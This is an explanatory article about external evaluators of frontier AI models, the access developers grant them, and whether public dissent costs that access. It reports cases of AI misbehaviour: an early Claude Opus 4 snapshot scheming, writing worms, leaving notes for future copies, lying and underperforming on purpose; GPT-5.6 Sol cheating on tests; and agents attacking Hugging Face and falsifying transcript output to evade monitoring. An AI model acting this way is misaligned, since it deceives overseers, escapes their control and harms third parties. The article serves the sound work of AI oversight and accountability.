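# Public dissent and future model access for AI evaluation organizations

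## Who tests AI models from outside, and who decides whether they get in?

Outside evaluators often test a new frontier AI model before its developer, the company that trained it, releases it. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The evaluators check whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network, whether it deceives the people it works for, and whether its safeguards hold. Some also review how the developer handles risk in general. No law requires developers to give evaluators access, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026); the EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluation but doesn't require it.

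Developers decide who gets pre-release access, meaning permission to test a model or see information about it before the public can use it. An evaluator dissents publicly when it states that a developer should not release a model or use it as planned, or that one of the developer's safety claims is wrong. Such dissent is awkward because the same developer decides whether the evaluator gets pre-release access to its next model.

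### The evaluators

Much of the outside testing that the public hears about comes from a handful of small research organizations, several of them nonprofits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies AI agents, models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. For most of its history, METR measured what agents can do. More recently, it has also studied whether they might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone would notice. METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free model access from them.

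Apollo Research looks for scheming, which is when a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. Its running list of assessments, *Scheming research*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored near-perfectly on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research. At SecureBio, virologists and molecular biologists question models by hand. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this OpenAI model gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks (work that could serve medicine or a weapon). Without the safeguards that OpenAI adds at the point of access, the model occasionally gave hazardous material without being asked, such as analysis of the pandemic potential of different viral mutations. Under a November 2026 agreement, Transluce, another nonprofit, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement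 with four firms*.

Commercial firms do some of this work too. Goodfire, which analyzes the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI debug its training runs and publish some of what it learns. The consulting firm Accenture has evaluators inside Anthropic, and NPR pointed out that Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, whose tools it promotes to other companies.

Government safety institutes also test frontier models. The two most relevant here are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They test for dangerous capabilities and try to break safeguards, and some of their work overlaps with Apollo's. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes simulations of how a model would behave if its own developer used it for safety research. Even these government bodies got access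 by agreement. In 2024, for example, OpenAI promised CAISI's predecessor early access to its next model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

Developers decide whether outside evaluators get access to their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a research paper on outside assessment, describes third-party access as dependent on developer discretion and says early access only rarely starts more than a few weeks before launch. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company by default shares models in the form it intends to release. It offers deeper access where an evaluation "necessitates" it, and OpenAI makes that judgment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power."

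Outsiders also have trouble seeing who got in. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that Google DeepMind frequently mentions third-party assessment without naming the third parties. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved in testing an unreleased model know which developer made it, and that they discuss it by codename. There are decent security reasons for this, but if a developer quietly stopped inviting an evaluator, the public might take a long time to notice.

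### What an evaluator gets to see

The basic form of access is through an API, an interface that lets software send prompts to the unreleased model and collect its answers. Researchers call this black-box access because the tester sees only the prompts and the answers.

Black-box access is much more useful when testers also get a "helpful-only" version of the model and its raw chain of thought. Commercial models refuse dangerous requests, so a tester who asks one about pathogens may learn only that the refusals work. A helpful-only version, which lacks the refusal training, shows what information the model can provide, which is roughly what a user could get by bypassing the safeguards. The raw chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. It helps a tester distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that is refusing or holding back. METR (2026)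 had both for its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with OpenAI's updated answers to a risk questionnaire.

With deeper access, a tester can use log-probabilities, the odds that a model assigns to each possible next word, to estimate how common a behavior is without sampling thousands of answers. Fine-tuning (further training on the tester's own data) can draw out abilities that prompts miss. White-box access, the deepest kind, exposes activations and gradients, the internal numbers that a model computes as it runs and learns. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that tests for deception increasingly need white-box access because models can now tell a test from real use and adjust their behavior. If a model behaves well only because it has detected the test, its transcripts will look fine.

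Evaluators also need information that access to the model can't provide, such as the developer's own test results, descriptions of its safeguards and records of past incidents. Embedded work, in which the evaluator's staff work inside the developer, gives the fullest access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) defines it by deep access to internal infrastructure, personnel and documentation.

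*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides external access into three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time. It proposes three access levels, each including everything in the level before it.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time |
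|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it before release, including helpful-only versions and earlier training checkpoints; read raw reasoning; switch safety filters off | System prompt, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal test results, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tune it, change how it samples words, read log-probabilities and the responses of safety filters | Detailed internal test methods, non-public tool settings | At least 20 business days |
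| AL3 | Read activations and gradients, inspect the safety filters directly | Full internal reports and transcripts, breakdown of training data, rules for employee access | More than 20 business days |

The levels are based on the authors' reading of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for developers that sign it to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't clearly define the word. The authors worked from public information, so they may have missed access that developers didn't announce. They found no case by January 2026 of outside evaluators getting white-box access to a closed model (one whose developer keeps the underlying files to itself). They think AL2 is clearly achievable.

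Practice falls furthest short on time. Even AL1 assumes 20 business days, yet the outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. More recently, NPR found that SecureBio had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026, and had cut the scope of its work to fit, but then got only four. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious problems, since they cannot build new tests or rerun the ones that failed. A longer window causes delay, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so the evaluator may have tested something rather different from what the public gets.

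Developers have reasons to limit access. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, a helpful-only model is dangerous if misused, and supporting evaluators takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that nondisclosure agreements, controlled interfaces and methods borrowed from other industries can handle most of these problems. That seems right for AL2 but is less obvious for AL3, where an evaluator might in principle reconstruct parts of the model.

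### Why testing after release is no substitute

Anyone can test a model once it is on sale and publish the result without permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 METR model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026. Three are labeled "no company involvement," and all three cover the Chinese model families DeepSeek and Qwen. The other 12, which cover every OpenAI and Anthropic model on the list, were partnerships.

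If testers wait until a model is public, their findings come too late to inform the decision to release it. A warning can still lead to a patch or a withdrawal, but the harm may have started. The public version is also harder to study because its safeguards mask what the model can do, and query limits can keep a tester from collecting enough data for a reliable result.

A larger problem is that some risks don't depend on a model's release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, lists theft of the model, misuse by the developer's own employees, and agents that pursue unintended goals while working inside the company. An outsider with a paid subscription can't see any of this, and neither can an evaluator who gets a model a week before launch if the company has been using it internally for months. METR ran into this limit with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had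 shared incidents in which the model misbehaved fairly openly, which METR found mildly reassuring because it suggested OpenAI would also catch worse behavior. But if a later model showed fewer incidents, METR could not tell whether it had improved or had learned to evade the monitoring. METR called that question "impossible to validate" in a traditional pre-release evaluation, because answering it requires access to the developer's internal systems.

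### From informal pilots to embedded staff

In early 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals and part of the Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. These were among the first tests of their kind. In 2024 METR described them as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight, although many people had taken them for audits. METR had worked under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally expected the results to inform the release. Its access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. With GPT-4, the team could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which was more capable in ways relevant to the risks being tested.

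Going by the public record in 2024, METR had received no special access since the first half of 2023. Its own list has no entries between the one on GPT-4 and Claude and the one on GPT-4o in August 2024. Google DeepMind had given UK AISI only minimal access to a model before release. It had also given some unnamed outside groups several weeks with Gemini 1.5 Pro and let them turn off the safety filters.

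Access has grown a great deal since then, especially in 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the study involved the most capable internal models at all four companies, and METR concluded that such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR also had a staff member spend three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and later did a similar exercise at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. In November 2026 OpenAI signed embedded agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, though Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI keeps a say over what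 the assessors see and whom they talk to.

The basis of the arrangement has changed much less. In its summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR said that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. METR added that OpenAI's review had not led it to change any conclusion, and that it supported working this way while the methods are still new. These warnings are close to what METR had said about the 2023 pilots.

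### Ways to disagree

An evaluator that dislikes what it finds has several options short of a public dispute, including advising the developer privately. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify, it asked outside assessors to review its method for estimating the worst that a malicious user could do with them. OpenAI changed parts of the method in response and published its reasons for rejecting the other suggestions. Much private advice is presumably never made public.

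An evaluator can also put a critical finding in the developer's own system card, the report that accompanies a new model. Apollo did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, raising the concern that the model's low rates of deception might partly reflect its awareness of being tested. People who read the card closely will see such a caveat, but the developer writes and edits the card.

*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), by the evaluator METR, disputes part of an Anthropic risk report on the grounds that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it. The review is public and meets the definition of dissent insofar as it disputes a safety claim, but it does not ask Anthropic to withhold anything.

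An evaluator that publicly opposes a release says the developer should not ship the model, or should not ship it on the planned terms. The evaluator is then disputing the decision as well as the evidence for it.

Finally, an evaluator can refuse, either by staying out of the assessment or by taking part and withholding a verdict. According to its list, Apollo Research examined a version of Claude Opus 4.6 but "declined to provide any formal assessment." A refusal denies the developer an endorsement, but it is hard to interpret. Readers cannot tell from that line alone whether the problem was the model, the access or the tests.

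An evaluator that openly opposes a release may lose the access it needs to test the next model, which could well be more dangerous. But if it keeps quiet to preserve that access, its testing may change nothing, while its name in the system card leads the public to think that someone independent has approved the release.

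## How does dependence on access change what evaluators publish?

A developer that dislikes an evaluator's work can respond in milder ways than shutting the evaluator out. It decides whether to invite the evaluator to test the next model, how much time to allow, which questions are in scope, how data is shared, how confidential material may be used, and who does the work. Developers make these decisions routinely, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a particular one was a punishment.

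### The means of pressure

A developer's bluntest option is to refuse access to its next model, which it can do without an announcement by not sending an invitation. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role* (2024), METR wrote that outside evaluators needed formal arrangements and access commitments, which it did not yet have. It has since built much of its program on invitations. Its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) set out a plan for regular industry-wide assessments, assembled from separate assessments done in partnership with each company. If a company declined to take part, the industry-wide assessments would be incomplete. METR also uses free model access from developers for its own research and engineering, so a break with one of them could hurt work unrelated to evaluating that company.

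A developer can also grant access but leave the evaluator too little time, as happened when SecureBio got four days with GPT-6 Astra instead of the agreed five. Even a generous schedule can shrink, because when the launch date is fixed, the developer's delays reduce the time left for evaluation. METR had two weeks in November 2025 to test OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Eight days in, it learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that it should ideally run its evaluations again. Nobody has suggested that the bug was deliberate. Two days later, METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report for review.

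Late data has much the same effect as a short schedule. In the same evaluation, METR sent OpenAI a list of questions about the model and the company on November 5 and received answers to the most critical ones on November 10. A developer that wanted to weaken an evaluation could answer such questions when little time remained to follow up, rather than refuse them.

Narrowing the scope is harder for readers to notice, because everything in the report can be accurate even if the most worrying question was never examined. Scope is negotiable even in the newest arrangements. Mother Jones pointed out that OpenAI acknowledged METR's embedded work under the November 2026 agreement would be less expansive than METR had proposed.

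Redaction, the removal of information at the developer's demand, has a legitimate purpose, since evaluators see trade secrets and security details. But developers can often demand more than the protection of that information requires. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published post. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review covered confidentiality and intellectual property, not conclusions about risk. OpenAI's legal rights were broader, so METR was relying on OpenAI to keep using them narrowly.

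Finally, the developer can choose a different evaluator. For GPT-5, OpenAI coordinated outside assessments of long-running autonomous work, scheming, laboratory planning and offensive hacking, among other things. A developer with that many testers could drop one and still truthfully advertise outside testing. Replacing a well-known evaluator would probably draw questions, especially if its results had appeared with every earlier model, but a small or new organization has less protection.

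### Why no threat is needed

Dependence on access can soften a report even if the developer never threatens anyone. Suppose an evaluator is drafting a report and has a sentence that is true, critical and not essential to the argument. The sentence would give readers a little more information, but it might annoy the company that decides on next year's access, and the evaluator doesn't know how much annoyance the company will tolerate. A prudent evaluator cuts it. The same reasoning applies to the next marginal sentence and to whether to fight a redaction. Each choice is easy to defend by itself, but together they can make the report noticeably gentler.

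The developer might not know that an evaluator softened its report, or might even have preferred the franker version. The evaluator acts on the reaction it expects, and that expectation could be wrong. This also makes the absence of open retaliation hard to interpret. Developers may tolerate criticism, or evaluators may have avoided publishing anything that would test whether they do.

Evaluators also have incentives to be candid. An evaluator's endorsement is useful to a developer only if people believe the evaluator would have been willing to withhold it. METR also depends on donors and readers who want accurate warnings, and it would lose a good deal if it were caught softening a conclusion. These incentives protect headline findings better than details, because outsiders may eventually discover that a major conclusion was wrong but will almost never discover that an evaluator left out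 an awkward paragraph.

Confidentiality rules also discourage evaluators from speaking publicly. Under METR's policy, as it stood in February 2026, staff should not comment on developers on the basis of non-public information. Outside official communications, they should also avoid blanket statements, such as saying that a company has nothing close to a certain level of capability. Specific comparisons, such as between two models' scores on autonomy tasks, are fine. Even confirming that METR *doesn't* have access to something counts as a slip, because it gives away information by exclusion. An organization that handles secrets needs rules like these, but they also make it awkward for METR's staff to say that a developer has stopped inviting them.

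### The Frontier Risk Report

METR has been unusually open about how these pressures affect its work. For its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, it prepared a private report for each of the four participating companies. Each company then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose before METR wrote the public report.

The four companies had no right to approve the public report itself. They received a draft a week before publication, explicitly as a notice, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR called this a meaningful improvement over earlier arrangements that required it to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. But a month later, METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol was again subject to an approval requirement.

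Each company could also withdraw for any reason, without METR telling the public, until it approved the use of its non-public information. A company could therefore read a private report about itself before deciding whether to stay. The four named companies stayed, but readers cannot know whether a fifth started and left.

There is a decent case for the silent exit. METR was asking four competitors to join a process with no established template, and it was easier for them to agree if they could leave without embarrassment. METR says its need for strong working relationships influenced the decision to offer this option. However, the company with the worst results has the most reason to leave, which could make the industry look safer than it is. The option also gives the evaluator a reason to keep the private report tolerable to the companies, since an offended company could leave and withdraw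 its evidence.

Even the companies that stayed could redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it acknowledged was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its key claims were removed without any notice to readers.

METR said it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment. It also tried not to invite salient comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. METR attributed such judgment calls in part to its need for good relationships with the companies.

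The omitted claims are the hardest of these to judge. Any careful author drops weak, peripheral claims, and METR would have been right to do so even with no relationship to protect. But if it cut weak claims against the companies and kept equally weak ones in their favor, the report would be biased toward the companies even though every sentence in it was sound. METR's summary doesn't address whether this happened, and METR itself might find it hard to tell.

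Leaving out comparisons has a more predictable effect. Readers got METR's overall finding about rogue deployments, but little help in working out which company was managing the risk worst. Customers and regulators could do more with a ranking, and the company at the bottom would have a reason to improve. But METR had planned from the start to combine its company assessments into an industry-wide picture, so it did not drop a ranking under pressure. Companies might well have refused to take part in one. A ranking could also make the company that disclosed the most look worse than its rivals only because METR knew less about them.

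### Six days at OpenAI

The terms were tighter when METR investigated a single company after a serious incident. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the conditions of their subsequent work at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three were METR staff, and the third, from Redwood Research, was on contract to METR.

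The evaluators had two days on site, from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31. OpenAI invited them back for August 5 and 6 and for August 15 and 16. They took no payment but used free model access worth roughly $400,000, and OpenAI raised the limits on how fast they could use it during the second and third visits. The records were so long that the evaluators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They said a similar investigation without AI help would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

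For the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts (records of individual agents' actions and reasoning) that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team didn't receive a broader set of 1,196 until the third visit. This set was selected with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board where the agents were coordinating. Each return visit led the researchers to expand and revise their report significantly. If OpenAI had ended their access after the first two days, the researchers would have based their published report on a much smaller sample that the company had picked.

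This sequence also counts somewhat in OpenAI's favor. The researchers noted gaps in their second draft and OpenAI responded with more data, so private criticism evidently got results here. OpenAI also raised their usage limits when they asked, and nine of its own researchers spoke with them in some depth during a busy period.

OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13. It said that a model first gained administrator access to the software the agents used to communicate on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. The researchers' own evidence supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. The scope also excluded similar unauthorized message boards in training since May and a compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after July 13, both of which OpenAI had already disclosed.

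The parties also agreed on seven questions. On July 28, the day before it reached the agreement, METR had published its view of what such an investigation should examine, so readers can compare its proposals with the agreed questions. The proposals in the table come partly from METR's comparison and partly from The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

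| What METR proposed to examine | The investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Which models took part | In scope |
| How the agents' reasoning developed | In scope |
| Whether agents concealed their actions | In scope |
| Whether agents worked together | In scope |
| Whether agents would have done worse things in other circumstances | Out of scope |
| Whether the incident was part of a broader pattern | Out of scope |
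| How the behavior arose in training | Out of scope |
| Experiments on the models involved | No access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and closed to its own researchers |

At OpenAI's request, one of the seven questions was whether the nature of the cybersecurity test had contributed to the misbehavior. The answer could shift some blame from the company's models to the test, but the question was fair. Many of the test's tasks turned out to be impossible, which led agents to look for ways to cheat.

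The parties agreed at the outset that the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, and that OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The researchers' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of raw chain of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. Where the two sides could agree on wording, the public report notes what kind of information is missing.

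OpenAI's comments covered more than confidentiality, and the authors changed "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. In a footnote, they wrote that they had been aware their work might discourage developers from bringing in outside researchers after future incidents. This concern affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction.

METR's concern here was whether any developer would let any outsider investigate a serious incident, not just whether METR itself would be invited back. That is a respectable concern, and it could lead even an evaluator with plenty of money and no plans to work with OpenAI again to soften a report for the sake of future investigations.

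### What readers can check

METR's work on GPT-5 in August 2025 already involved redactions. Lucas Sato of METR later said the published report left out details and specific wording from an "assurance checklist," some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on August 1. He said that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought the review was reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as robust formal oversight.

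METR used the checklist to ask OpenAI about matters it could not settle by testing the model. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that its measurements were not misleading. So some of the missing detail concerned evidence METR had relied on, and readers had to accept METR's assessment of it.

By November, METR was disclosing more. Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max summarizes OpenAI's assurances in a table and warns that METR had not independently verified them. METR also gave the dates when it received each version of the model. But METR had assumed an upper limit on how capable OpenAI's models could become over the following six months, and the table includes only a statement that OpenAI shared confidential information related to that assumption. METR found the information reassuring, but readers can't tell whether that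 was justified.

METR has fairly consistently answered doubts about its independence by standing by its conclusions. It said OpenAI's review changed neither its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol nor its tone, and it had said the same about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It stood by the claims and conclusions of the Frontier Risk Report despite the compromises it had described. For the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues stood by their substantive claims and conclusions about the questions in scope, but they could not say the tone was unchanged because they had edited it after hearing from OpenAI. They don't say in which direction they changed it, and some of the edits may have just made the report clearer.

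Critics object that the public has to take all this on trust. Mother Jones made a related complaint about OpenAI's control over the November 2026 assessments. A reader commenting under METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." The public has no earlier drafts to compare with the published versions and no list of the claims METR dropped. METR's statements about redactions help, but METR decides which redactions were important enough to mention.

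Some evidence supports METR's side. Unflattering findings do get published. In a post that OpenAI had to approve, METR reported that it had detected GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on tests at a higher rate than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The Hugging Face report was not good publicity for OpenAI either. Nearly everything known about METR's restraint comes from METR, which could have kept quiet about it. It seems reasonable to believe METR when it says it stands by its published conclusions, but that assurance doesn't cover what the reports would have contained if METR had not needed the companies' cooperation.

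### Suppressed findings, softer wording and missing questions

Dependence on access could affect a report in three ways. A developer could block a conclusion that the evaluator wanted to publish. An evaluator could soften a finding by choosing gentler wording, dropping a supporting detail or leaving out a comparison. Or the evaluator might never investigate a question.

These reports document developers removing evidence, but not suppressing a conclusion about risk. METR's redaction statements offer some protection for the Frontier Risk Report and the Hugging Face investigation, because METR would have had to make a false statement to hide the removal of something it considered important. There is no such protection where an evaluator cannot publish at all, as with the 2023 pilots, or where a company can withdraw silently. In those cases, a developer could suppress a conclusion without leaving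 a public trace.

A contract has kept at least one important fact from the public, though not a safety finding. Epoch AI, a research organization, developed the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch AI's contract barred it from disclosing this until OpenAI announced o3, a model that had set a record on the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI later said the organization should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership from the start.

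Softening is publicly known because METR admitted to it. The admissions show that relationships influenced decisions about redactions and drafting, but not how much. The changes might be limited to a few adjectives and colorful examples, or they might also have hidden a pattern that readers would have cared about and that no single omission would reveal. An outside reader can't tell which without the drafts.

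The missing questions are the best documented of the three, since the Hugging Face report lists the topics it could not cover. They may also be the most serious loss, because a reader can sometimes infer a softened finding from the surrounding evidence but has no evidence to work from when a question was never investigated. The topics left out at OpenAI included how the behavior arose in training and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, both of which would be especially important to someone deciding whether the next model is safe.

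The agreement excluded those topics, but the record doesn't establish whether OpenAI feared the answers or had another reason. Two days was not enough to trace a behavior back through a model's training, and the company's own investigation was still underway. Readers can see the gap this clearly only because METR had published its own list first. If an evaluator expects a refusal and never asks to cover a topic, no document will show that it was missing.

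## Has criticism cost an evaluator its access?

Developers have usually kept working with the evaluators that criticized them. The risk still gives small evaluators reason to worry, as Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026). If an auditor publishes a report that looks unfavorable to a company, he asked, "Is my business going to dry up?" The table lists six criticisms of OpenAI or Anthropic since 2025, none of which led to a known withdrawal of access.

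| What the evaluator said | Where it appeared | Access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| METR had too little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR's own write-up | METR tested GPT-5 and later models |
| Apollo advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Anthropic's system card | Apollo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a version of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Agents at four companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment (May 2026) | METR's own report | Anthropic gave METR employee-level access in October 2026 |
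| GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests at a record rate (June 2026) | METR's own post, with OpenAI's approval | OpenAI let METR work inside the company from July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol occasionally gave hazardous biological information unasked (2026) | SecureBio's own report | SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra, for four days instead of the agreed five |
| OpenAI's agents had worked together to attack Hugging Face (August 2026), and its monitoring of agents had flaws (October 2026) | Reports by METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November 2026, narrower than METR had proposed |

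### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Only the second row involves an evaluator advising a developer not to deploy a model. Anthropic published the advice in its system card for Claude Opus 4. It had hired Apollo to look for blind spots in its assessment by testing an early snapshot, a version of the model saved partway through development, for sabotage and deception.

Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. In some tests the snapshot tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. When testers asked follow-up questions, it sometimes kept lying. It could also underperform on purpose if it learned from the test materials that a high score would keep it from being deployed.

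Apollo objected to how often the snapshot schemed when deception was useful, and wrote that "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally." "Internally" meant that Anthropic's own staff shouldn't use it either. Apollo gave this advice even though it didn't think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming.

Anthropic published the advice and said the findings largely matched what its own staff had seen. It blamed most of the behavior on a fault it had not yet fixed. The snapshot was far too willing to obey harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text that a business gives the model before a conversation begins. Most of Apollo's tests used a system prompt that told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost," and none used a typical prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant. Anthropic also thought that artificial details, such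 as a company called "SocialMedia Co.," made the absolute level of risk uncertain. It still called the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning.

While fixing the fault, Anthropic discovered that it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It improved the model's behavior through several changes to training, then released the model without results from Apollo's tests on the final version. It relied on its own automated audits of similar scenarios, which led it to believe that the final model behaved roughly like others already on the market.

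A commenter in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it "a strange choice" to get such a warning and then not hire Apollo again for the final evaluation. The same commenter thought other companies were far worse because they admitted no risks. Apollo did not get to check the repair of the problem it had found, possibly because Anthropic wanted to avoid a second bad verdict or ran out of time before the launch.

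Apollo got access to later Claude models, so its advice didn't end the relationship. This is evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism, but this criticism was fairly easy to tolerate. Apollo objected to a version that Anthropic was already replacing, for reasons that Anthropic largely accepted, in a document that Anthropic wrote. The same objection would have harmed Anthropic much more if Apollo had made it about the finished model, on its own website, in the week of the launch.

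### METR's return to OpenAI

METR has criticized OpenAI repeatedly, mostly in METR's own publications. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR complained that it had less time to test o3 and o4-mini than the earlier o1. It also described o3's tendency to manipulate tests in its favor. OpenAI rejected the suggestion that it was compromising on safety. METR had tested GPT-5 by August 2025, and that November OpenAI was promoting outside assessments as protection against its own blind spots.

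In 2026, an evaluator again got access after publishing unfavorable findings. METR published its findings about cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26. On July 21, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood began a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, testing the system that monitors its AI agents. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public on October 22.

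METR also publicly asked for access and got some. The Decoder reported that after the attack on Hugging Face, METR called for independent researchers to investigate serious incidents at AI companies, or at least to review the companies' own investigations. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, had also publicly urged an investigation. OpenAI agreed to one, and METR hired him as a contractor for it.

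The resulting August report was terrible publicity for OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues described agents that had learned to make their transcripts show one command while they ran another. In more than 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified output this way, though every case the researchers saw was an easily noticed trial of the method. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* said the report laid the groundwork for "the first great national panic over AI safety." Within days Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about human extinction.

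Even so, the report was milder criticism of OpenAI than its effects suggest. It documented what the agents had done, but its scope excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how good its internal investigation was and how it planned to fix the problem. The authors thanked OpenAI for the transcripts and said that sharing them set "an excellent precedent." They did not oppose a release or dispute a safety claim.

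On November 16, OpenAI named METR as one of its four embedded evaluators. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (training in which a model practices tasks and learns from a score), including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. METR had wanted a broad survey of misalignment and, according to the newsletter thezvi, had also asked to analyze internal incidents, citing Hugging Face as an example. OpenAI and METR have tentatively agreed on a second, broader test of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

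The narrower scope could be a penalty for August or an attempt to avoid a repeat, but a wish to protect trade secrets could have led to much the same limits. OpenAI didn't grant a request to look at its internal incidents, a subject close to what had embarrassed it. However, it had been restricting METR before there was any report to punish. The Wall Street Journal found that the scope of the Hugging Face investigation had caused friction inside the company. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from its intellectual property, while METR's main technical contact there, Tomek Korbak, worried that METR wouldn't see enough. OpenAI also limited the other three evaluators in November. It kept all four out of its internal Slack messages, as Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's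 *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Anthropic went further with the same critic, METR. In October 2026 it gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Five months earlier, METR had published its Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic and other companies. So a reputation for criticism doesn't by itself keep an evaluator out. But METR's most damaging report was about OpenAI, and nobody knows whether Anthropic would have given as much access if that report had been about Anthropic.

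### The dismissals at OpenAI

Some of OpenAI's own employees did lose their access, along with their jobs. Around the start of October 2026, the company fired the safety researchers Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

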